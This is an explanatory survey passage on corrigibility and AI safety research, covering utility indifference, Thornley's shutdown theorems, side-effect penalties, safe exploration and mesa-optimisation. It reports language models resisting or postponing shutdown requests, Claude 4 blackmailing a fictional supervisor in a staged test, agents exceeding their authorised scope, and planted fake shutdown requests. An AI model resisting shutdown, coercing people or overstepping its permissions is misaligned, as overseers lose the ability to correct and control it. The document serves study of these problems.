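The simplest way to combine the two utility functions is to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down. Suppose completing its task gives the agent a utility of 100, shutting down gives it 20, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 20 = 60$. If it can block the button and doing so lowers its utility by 10, it gets 90 for certain, so it blocks the button. With a shutdown reward of 300, the agent would expect 200 from leaving the button alone and 300 from getting someone to press it. It might even deliberately do something harmful so that the programmers press it. A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's expected utility from the task changes.

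Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a payment that adjusts itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes an action $a_1$, makes an observation $o$ that shows whether someone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action $a_2$. Its utility is

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if nobody pressed} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if someone pressed} \end{cases}$$

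where

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{nobody presses};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{someone presses};\, a_1].$$

The first term of $f$ gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second term subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Each first action therefore has the same expected utility whether or not someone presses the button, so the agent has no incentive to make a press more or less likely. Once someone has pressed, $f$ is a fixed number that the second action can't affect, so the agent maximises $U_S$ and shuts down.

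The construction fails the requirement about subagents and successors. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that begins a construction project and has to write the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose it takes slightly more effort to write software that obeys the shutdown button:

| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| $U_N$ if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
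| $U_S$ if someone presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation $f$ | 99 − 0 = 99 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
| Total if someone presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent writes software that ignores the button, because this earns one more point in either case. A larger disaster would not change its choice, since the compensation would grow by the same amount. *Utility indifference*, a page on the forum LessWrong, treats any minus sign in front of a utility function as a warning. It reports that an earlier version of the technique also had a minus sign, and that Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had found a flaw in that version. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's version avoids the problem with subagents but still makes the agent act as though it held false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles.

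False beliefs cause trouble in the version above too. Before it sees the button, the agent behaves as if nothing will ever press it. Suppose $U_N$ gives 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so an agent that assumes no press values building the arm at 10. This violates the requirement not to cause a press. For the same reason, the agent would remove a device that presses the button on heads, which violates the requirement not to prevent a press.

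Soares and colleagues thought that a better theory of counterfactuals might solve the problem with the coin. The problem with the machinery looked harder to fix, because it comes from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent. They also saw a conflict between the requirements. If an agent is meant to maximise $U_N$, it is unclear how much effort it should spend on keeping its successors obedient. If it gave this absolute priority, it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. Writing $U_S$ is also difficult, because an agent in charge of a half-finished building could endanger people nearby if it stopped work immediately.

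### Deference and interruption

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley tried to show that a machine would defer to a person if it was uncertain what the person wanted. Their game is a form of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine helps a person whose goal it has to learn. The machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the action's true value is $U$ and the person always decides correctly, proposing has an expected value of $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, which is never less than that of acting or switching off without asking.

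Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth 10 and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average, and proposing the action to a person who always decides correctly is worth 6. If the person decides wrongly a fraction $e$ of the time, proposing is worth $6(1 - e) - 4e = 6 - 10e$, which beats acting only if $e$ is below 0.4. If the machine becomes 95 per cent sure that the action is good, it will propose only if $e$ is below 0.05. So in this example the machine defers only while the person is less likely to be wrong than the machine is. That is sensible if the machine's probabilities are sound, but a shutdown button is most useful when the machine is confident and mistaken. In 2018 Ryan Carey showed that programming errors can remove the machine's incentive to obey.

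Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind dealt with a different problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their example is a robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for more reward, carry boxes in from outside. Whenever it rains, a person interrupts the robot and brings it back in. The robot may learn from these interruptions that going outside brings little reward, although the designer only wanted to keep it dry.

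Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Both Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, estimate the long-run value $Q(s, a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step to a new state $s'$ with reward $r$, they move the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \quad \text{(Q-learning)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r + \gamma\, Q(s', a') \quad \text{(Sarsa)},$$

where $a'$ in Sarsa is the action that actually follows. Say that a box from outside is worth 10, sorting indoors is worth 6, and interruptions occur half the time. If later rewards count in full, Sarsa values going outside at about 5 and the robot stays in. Q-learning uses the best available next action, whatever the person then made the robot do, so it values going outside at 10.

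Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, given certain conditions on exploration, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The result is about bias in learning and does not cover an agent that understands its off-switch and makes plans about it. An agent that acts as if interruptions will not happen also has no reason to keep the switch working.

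### Thornley's theorems

These proposals all concern particular designs. Thornley (2024), a philosopher, asked in *The shutdown problem* which general features of an agent's preferences make it tamper with its shutdown button. His three theorems also cover agents that do not maximise expected utility.

In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and it loses nothing by tampering. The theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and doesn't care about tampering for its own sake. It also assumes transitivity (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C) and two other conditions on how the agent ranks gambles. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which it keeps running, and to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which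 it shuts down.

An agent with no preference either way would be safe, but the Second Theorem implies that this is hard to arrange. Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can have a short run or a long one and discover between zero and five facts in either, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of equal length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. It must then prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs, and each preference could give it a reason to tamper with the button.

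The Third Theorem covers cases where avoiding shutdown requires a sacrifice. Suppose the agent prefers a certain long run to shutting down, and is patient enough to give up a little utility now for a larger gain later in that run. It then prefers the long run with the early sacrifice to the original long run and so, by transitivity, to shutting down without making the sacrifice. It will therefore give up some utility now to avoid a shutdown later, and a more patient agent will give up more.

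Thornley uses the theorems to guide the search for a solution, since a safe agent has to violate at least one of their conditions. An agent that cannot think one step ahead would be useless. Developers could try to train an aversion to tampering, but he doubts anyone could be confident that the aversion was strong and general enough. Armstrong's indifferent agents violate one of the conditions because their preference between two options depends on what else is available.

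Thornley chose to give up completeness, an assumption of the Second Theorem. An agent with complete preferences that prefers neither of two options must be indifferent between them. Without completeness, it can also have a preferential gap, which a small improvement to one option may not close. A person who is indifferent between tea and coffee will take the tea if it comes with a biscuit, but someone with no preference between two very different careers may still have none after a small pay rise in one of them. In a post also called *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proposes solving the problem with an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length and gaps between runs of different lengths. It tries to do well however long it runs, without favouring a longer run.

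### The price of incomplete preferences

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment on this idea by Carissa Cullen and colleagues. They trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button made the episode longer. The training reward encouraged the agents to vary the length of their episodes. If $\Pr(l)$ is the probability that an agent brings about length $l$, and $C$ is the number of coins it collects, the two measures of success are

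$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l \Pr(l) \log_2 \Pr(l), \qquad \text{Usefulness} = \sum_l \Pr(l)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}[C \mid l]}{\text{most coins possible in length } l}.$$

The agents learned to score nearly as high as possible on both. Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out too much. Suppose a short episode offers one coin and a long one offers three. An agent that picks each length half the time and collects every coin within reach scores perfectly on both measures but averages two coins, while an ordinary agent that always lengthens the episode gets three. If the long episode offered 99 coins, the averages would be 50 and 99. The loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. The loss matters most when the agent controls how long it runs. An operator who decided the length instead, and could restart an agent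 that had stopped early, would lose much less.

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorems support the argument for existential risk. That argument needs agents that would resist shutdown when people ask them to stop and their actions would otherwise cause a catastrophe. The First Theorem involves no such request. A request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that cares about harm should take it into account, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also be averse to tampering with its shutdown button after being asked to stop. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who prefers to eat what he picks up on a walk but drops it when told to.

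This is a fair point about what the theorems prove, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants a shutdown button in case training has failed to make the agent care about harm or people's wishes. Thorstad accepts that one could defend that assumption, but thinks it needs its own argument.

Thorstad has a similar complaint about a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. In an unfamiliar situation where the agent has many options besides shutting down, most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that trained models generalise better than this assumption implies, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino one.

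### Shutdown tests on language models

By 2025 researchers could test these ideas on language models. Thorstad regards the work of Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues as the most comprehensive study up to that point. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3, zero for GPT-5 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. When told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted 2 per cent of the time.

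Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of DeepMind's interpretability team, found in 2025 that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the prompt explained how to allow the shutdown. Their evidence suggests that the models were mostly trying to finish a task under unclear instructions. Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues used a single harmless task, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. The results are still a problem for operators, who may not have time in an emergency to find the wording that works.

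One ambiguity is whether a shutdown message really comes from the operator. It could also be a prompt injection, which is text that an outsider plants in the material a model reads in order to hijack it. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, a team that includes Thornley, gave models a way to check. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents doing programming work and let the model verify a digital signature before it replied. Over 63,000 tests of seven models, the rate of non-compliance was 0.8 per cent on one set of benchmark tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6 per cent on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' sessions. They also ran smaller tests without signatures, and others in which they planted a fake request in a data file, where the right response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

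| Model | Non-compliance with signature check (%) | Non-compliance without check (%) | Stopped for planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

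Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests to stop, but it obeyed every request it could verify and only one fake. Much of its apparent resistance may be caution about who sent the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped, even when the request was fake in most cases. An evaluation that counted only refusals to stop would rank Gemini well ahead of Fable on unsigned requests and miss that an outsider could easily halt Gemini.

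Some resistance remained even when requests were signed. In the developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the non-compliant replies came after the system had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one request, then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. In another test, it received a token-budget warning with an instruction to stop and treated it as a reason to work faster. On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant models issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay, often giving no reason. A monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would therefore miss most cases.

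A strong habit of finishing tasks explains these results better than a drive for self-preservation does, though a model's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. The results also provide little evidence about models that plan ahead to avoid shutdown. The benchmark tests replayed recordings and did not execute the model's commands, and an operator can normally stop a program without its agreement. The evidence for more strategic behaviour comes from staged scenarios. In one that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who was planning to shut it down.

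### The vase and the choice of baseline

Even with a corrigible agent, someone has to notice a mistake in time to correct it. Limiting side effects would reduce the harm done before then. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for moving the box and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes four steps and breaks the vase, for a score of 6. Going around the vase takes six steps and scores 4, so the robot takes the direct route. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would also need penalties for damaging electrical sockets, walls and everything else in the room.

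A more general approach is to penalise change. Amodei and colleagues first consider a penalty on the distance $d(s_t, s_0)$ between the room's present state and its starting state. Suppose the penalty is 3 points for each object that has changed. Both routes move the box, but the direct route also breaks the vase. The direct route now scores $6 - 6 = 0$ and the way round scores $4 - 3 = 1$, so the robot goes round the vase.

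Now suppose a colleague in the room is about to drink a cup of coffee. The empty cup will count as another changed object, and the robot's score will fall from 1 to −2. If the robot can keep the colleague away from the cup by spending one extra step, it will, because it then scores 0. Since the penalty applies to every difference from the starting state, whoever causes it, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing anything.

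The obvious fix is to change the baseline, which is the state the robot compares the room to. Amodei and colleagues suggest using the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing. The coffee disappears in both cases, so the robot leaves the colleague alone. But this baseline can cause a new problem, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a vase on a conveyor belt. The robot earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt before it falls from the end and breaks. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. After collecting its reward, the robot can therefore avoid the side-effect penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

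A stepwise baseline avoids this by comparing each of the robot's actions with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, and putting it back incurs a penalty. But doing nothing isn't always harmless. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box should not suddenly go limp, and suggest using a policy already known to be safe as the baseline instead. The measured change also depends on how the designer describes the room. A spinning fan may count as a constant state or as one that never stops changing.

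### Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

Counting changed objects treats a moved box like a broken vase, although only the box can go back. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which measures the options that the agent has closed off. For a current state $s$, a baseline state $s'$ and the set $S$ of all possible states, the deviation is

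$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big),$$

where $R(s; x)$ runs from 0, if the agent cannot get from $s$ to $x$, up to 1, if it can get there immediately. The agent's reward falls by $\beta$ times this deviation.

Suppose the room has only four states, with the box on the left or the right and the vase intact or broken, ignoring how long it takes to get from one state to another. From the baseline, the agent can reach all four. It can still reach all four after moving the box, because it can move the box back. After breaking the vase, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase, so the deviation is 2/4 = 0.5. With $\beta = 6$, the penalty is 3 points. The direct route now scores 3 and the way round still scores 4, since moving the box no longer incurs a penalty.

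Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in grid worlds designed to bring out bad incentives. An agent using relative reachability with a stepwise baseline avoided side effects without interfering with others or undoing its own work. Simpler baselines failed, as did a cruder measure that only checked whether the agent could still return to the baseline state.

Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a related method, attainable utility preservation. The agent gets a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task, and the penalty depends on how much an action changes its ability to achieve them:

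$$R'(s, a) = R(s, a) - \frac{\lambda}{N(s)} \sum_i \big| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \big|.$$

Here $Q_i$ is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal $i$ after an action, $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $N(s)$ is a scaling factor. Because the formula takes the absolute value, it also penalizes the agent for gaining power. Suppose an operator is about to switch the agent off, and the agent could score 8 on an auxiliary goal if it does nothing and 20 if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch then adds 12 to the sum. Relative reachability would add nothing, because an agent that stays on loses no options.

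Turner and colleagues reported in 2020 that their agent achieved the best outcome in all five grid worlds, although its auxiliary goals were random and had nothing to do with vases or switches. A version that penalised only losses disabled its off-switch. A second 2020 paper used SafeLife, a much larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, die or stay stable according to simple rules. The agent had to build or remove certain patterns without wrecking others. With a single random auxiliary goal, Turner's agent generally did less damage than a standard one but performed modestly worse.

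Turner's penalty works even with random goals, which is surprising and probably the best evidence that a simple formula can capture something general about side effects. Amodei and colleagues had been less successful with empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions can carry about the future. A button that cuts power to a million homes has only two settings, so it counts as a single bit of empowerment. Penalising empowerment could also lead a robot to smash a vase to lose the option of breaking it later. Armstrong pointed out a weakness in Turner's penalty too. An agent could build a helper that pursues the task without any penalty, while keeping its own abilities almost unchanged. Utility indifference had failed because of the same gap, since the agent had no reason to build machines that obeyed the shutdown button.

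### Language models and authorised scope

Work on impact measures slowed down after about 2020, as researchers turned to language models. The measures were hard to apply, though nobody had shown that they could not work. Relative reachability needs a list of possible states and a way to tell which ones the agent can reach. Attainable utility preservation needs a learned value for each auxiliary goal and an action that meaningfully counts as doing nothing. A chatbot affects the world mainly through what people do after reading its answers, which neither formula can easily represent.

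The original vase example also became somewhat less persuasive, because language models are trained on a lot of text about vases and usually treat them as things the user wants to keep. Amodei and colleagues had suggested that a system might learn from many tasks which side effects to avoid. Training on human text and feedback does some of this without a separate penalty.

Agents that work with files, accounts and networks have since made the problem practical again. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Like the robot with the vase, an agent that goes beyond its scope does something the task did not call for while pursuing the task.

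But the size of an agent's impact doesn't show whether it stayed within its scope. An impact penalty would be larger for deleting an old database on request than for reading a private mailbox without permission, because reading the mailbox changes almost nothing. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have been a violation even if they had left every file unchanged. Access controls and explicit permissions address unauthorized access more directly.

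An impact measure could still help with actions an agent has permission to take but shouldn't, such as emptying a folder that nobody has backed up. An operator can copy a computer system, unlike an office, then let the agent act in one copy and compare it with the untouched one. The untouched copy is a usable baseline for changes inside the system, but not for the effects of messages the agent sends to the outside world.

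## Safe exploration and unfamiliar conditions

Even with a flawless reward function, a cleaning robot can cause an accident while it is still learning (the problem of safe exploration) or later, in a building unlike the one where it learned (distributional shift).

### The risk in trial and error

An agent that always did what had worked best so far would never discover anything better, so reinforcement learning algorithms make it try actions whose results it cannot predict. One common rule, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action some small fraction of the time. In a video game, the worst outcome is a lost life, but a robot helicopter that tries a random action near the ground may crash. Amodei and colleagues add that cleverer exploration could be more dangerous than random actions, because an agent that follows a bad plan for a long time can do more harm than one that makes a single bad move.

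Engineers often keep an exploring agent safe by programming a response to each known danger. For example, a robot helicopter can be programmed to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if there are only a few dangers and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. But it often takes very little knowledge to tell which experiments are dangerous. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and doesn't need to know much about tigers to see that the book is safer.

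Amodei and colleagues list several ways to use such knowledge. An agent can start from expert demonstrations, practise in a simulator, or explore freely only where it could recover even from its worst action, as a drone can high above the ground. It can also ask a person before doing anything risky, though it may need to explore too often or too fast for anyone to keep up.

### A limit on expected cost

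In 2019 OpenAI proposed a standard way to state the problem. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommended constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps safety out of the reward function. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d.$$

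Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The cost $c_t$ is 1 if the agent does something unsafe at that step and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the designer's limit on the expected total cost.

OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Safety Gym* (2019), explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose a trip earns $10. Driving fast gives 120 trips and 3 collisions a week, and driving carefully gives 80 trips and 1 collision. With a fine of $100, fast driving earns $900 and careful driving earns $700, so the car drives fast. With a fine of $300, fast driving earns $300 and careful driving earns $500, so the car drives carefully. With a fine of $1,000, even careful driving loses money, so the car stays parked. The right fine also depends on the fare. If a trip earned $20, the car would drive fast even with a fine of $300.

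In the constrained version, the designer instead sets a limit of one collision a week. The usual algorithm, a Lagrangian method, treats the fine $\lambda$ as something to adjust during training. It improves the policy's score on

$$\sum_t r_t - \lambda \Big(\sum_t c_t - d\Big)$$

while raising $\lambda$ whenever costs exceed the limit and lowering it when they are below. The designer never has to guess the fine.

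Someone still has to decide what counts as unsafe, so critics could say that the constraint only moves the alignment problem from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that a machine can learn costs from human feedback, as it can rewards. They also expect learned costs to transfer better, because a rule against hitting people applies to any job, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another. This is a good reason to keep the two functions separate, although a learned cost function could misjudge unfamiliar situations just as a learned reward function could.

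The limit also applies only to the average cost per episode. An agent that did something unsafe at all 1,000 steps of one episode and behaved perfectly in the next 39 would have an average cost of 25. If a danger is unacceptable even once, the designer needs a stricter constraint, such as a cap on the probability of a high total cost or a separate limit for every state.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for comparing algorithms. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without entering danger zones, breaking vases or hitting moving objects. There are three robots: a simple one that slides on a plane, a small car and a four-legged walker called Doggo. The layout changes in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe path. Eighteen environments have safety constraints, and nine have none so that researchers can check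 whether an agent can do the task at all.

The team tested two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, a Lagrangian version of each, and a method called Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which tries to respect the limit at every update. The limit was 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. These are the averages over the eighteen constrained environments, scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1 on everything:

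| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost during all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian agents roughly kept to the limit but lost most of the reward. They earned almost none with the Doggo robot, although ordinary PPO had taught it to walk. CPO broke the limit in nearly every environment. This contradicted a result in the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, on which Achiam himself was the lead author.

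The last column is the closest measure of safe exploration, because it counts every unsafe step the agent took while learning. Even the best agents took about a quarter as many unsafe steps as an agent that ignored safety. Ray and colleagues say that standard algorithms of this type cannot avoid unsafe steps, because they have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. These agents also started with no knowledge of the world, including the kind found in the book about tigers.

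### Control systems and language models

Safe exploration is now mostly a topic in robotics and control engineering. Ji, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University released *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym that researchers still use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) used it to test safety filters, which check each action the agent proposes and replace any that would be unsafe. The paper proves that, with a sufficiently permissive filter, the agent eventually does as well as one trained directly under hard constraints. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* had already recommended blocking dangerous actions rather than punishing them, because a large later reward can outweigh a punishment. A filter works only if its designers already know what is dangerous, so it suits machines with well-understood physics.

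*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a field test in which an agent controlled the cooling of two commercial buildings. The agent recommended settings to the existing controllers and returned control to the ordinary system when it had no safe action. It judged safety by comparing several models' predictions, and how much they disagreed, with the limit on each constrained quantity. The survey counts this as evidence from two experiments, well short of a broad rollout. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has a chapter on these methods, with applications to drones and communications networks.

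Language models made safe exploration less central to AI safety because they do most of their learning without acting. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of text that people have already written, so it can learn about dangers without encountering them. When developers later train it by reinforcement learning, its exploratory actions are mostly pieces of text produced inside a closed environment, where a terrible output gets a low score and nobody else sees it.

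This is less true of agents that use tools, because a command can affect real systems if the test environment is not properly closed. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that such agents reach outside systems. But they have usually learned from their training text that deleting a database is harmful, while the Safety Gym agents had to learn from experience that hitting a vase was penalized.

### Reweighting the training data

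In discussing distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues call the training distribution $p_0$ and the distribution in use $p^*$. Developers usually have plenty of labelled examples from $p_0$ and few or none from $p^*$. Amodei and colleagues want a model that often performs well on $p^*$ and can detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help.

One classical method, importance weighting, estimates performance on $p^*$ from the labelled examples. It gives each training input $x$ the weight $w(x) = p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so inputs that are more common in use than in training count for more.

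Suppose a speech recogniser's training recordings are 90 per cent quiet and 10 per cent noisy, but half of all recordings in use are noisy. It gets 2 per cent of words wrong in quiet recordings and 30 per cent wrong in noisy ones. Its average error on the training distribution is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 30 = 4.8$ per cent. A quiet recording gets the weight $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and a noisy one gets $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The weighted average is then

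$$0.9 \times 0.56 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 5 \times 30 \approx 16 \text{ per cent},$$

which is the true error in use.

The trouble starts when noisy recordings are rare in training. The variance of the weights is

$$\operatorname{Var}(w) = \sum_x \frac{p^*(x)^2}{p_0(x)} - 1,$$

and it grows quickly as $p_0$ moves away from $p^*$. A rule of thumb says that $n$ weighted recordings are worth about $n/(1 + \operatorname{Var}(w))$ recordings from the conditions of use. If half the recordings in use are noisy, this gives:

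| Noisy share in training | Weight of a noisy recording | Variance of the weights | Worth of 1,000 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 5 | 1.8 | 360 |
| 1% | 50 | 24 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 249 | 4 |

In the last row, a sample of 1,000 contains about one noisy recording, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how the recogniser happened to do on it. If training contains no noisy recordings, the method gives no information about them. Real inputs also differ in many ways at once. If recordings differed in ten independent respects, each with the same 10 per cent against 50 per cent split, 1,000 of them would be worth less than one.

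The method also assumes that the correct output for a given input is the same in training and in use. This assumption fails if, for example, the same sound is a different word in another dialect. Amodei and colleagues consider it very strong and point out that nobody can test it without labels from $p^*$, so a system that relies on it may fail silently.

### Performing well and knowing when not to answer

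*Concrete Problems* also mentions the less elegant approach of training a model on many distributions and hoping it copes with a new one. One of the six authors had found that this worked for speech recognition. This approach became the main route to the first aim. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of varied audio from the internet. On a standard benchmark it did about as well as a model trained on that benchmark's own training data, but on other recordings it made about 55 per cent fewer errors on average. OpenAI's image model CLIP had shown the same pattern in 2021. CLIP and a conventional classifier both scored 76 per cent on the standard ImageNet photographs, but on sketches of the same kinds of objects CLIP scored 60 per cent and the conventional classifier 25 per cent.

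The training data for these models covered so much that fewer conditions were new to them. This is an improvement for users, but the models didn't learn to handle arbitrary new conditions, so there is no guarantee that they will work well in the conditions that are still unfamiliar.

Progress on the second aim has been slower. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent are correct. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google tested many methods on corrupted images. Calibration got worse under every method as the corruption increased, though least for ensembles, which average several separately trained networks. Detecting unfamiliar inputs also proved difficult. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models rated pictures of house numbers,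 which they had never seen, as more probable than the animals and vehicles.

Language models start out fairly well calibrated but can lose that calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions but much less so after further training to make it a useful assistant. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues attributed part of the problem to how tests are scored. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 per cent confident. Most leading benchmarks used the first kind of scoring.

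Also in 2025, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta tested twenty leading models on questions that had no answer or were missing information. They found that training models to reason made them 24 per cent worse, on average, at declining to answer.

In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1 per cent of transcriptions by the speech recogniser Whisper contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. This happened more often for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder, whose speech contains longer pauses. The kind of recogniser that *Concrete Problems* called for would have assigned low confidence to its output for those pauses.

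### Good performance in pursuit of the wrong goal

Amodei and colleagues mostly worried that a system would misunderstand new conditions. But a system can also understand them, keep all its skills and use those skills for something its designers did not want.

The reward-modeling agenda came close to describing this with the reward-result gap. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* defines the gap as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the agent seems to be optimising, as recovered from its behaviour by perfect inverse reinforcement learning. Most of the causes it lists are problems with training, such as rewards that are too sparse, too little exploration, or training that stalls. It also mentions changes in the environment, but it does not discuss an agent that earns full reward throughout training because it is pursuing a different goal.

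Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) focused on that case in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well by some objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search, so it isn't an optimiser. A training algorithm is an optimiser, and the network it produces might be one too. They call a network that is an optimiser a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they give as the opposite of "meta".

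A mesa-optimiser's objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, rather than something a person wrote down. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so training cannot distinguish them. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may skilfully navigate to the red objects.

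Hubinger and colleagues describe this as one kind of reward-result gap and name two separate problems. Outer alignment means making the training objective match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means making the network's own objective match the training objective. The reward-result gap is broader than inner alignment because it concerns behaviour, so it also covers an agent that is merely clumsy. Inner alignment concerns what the network computes and applies only if the network contains an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent goal.

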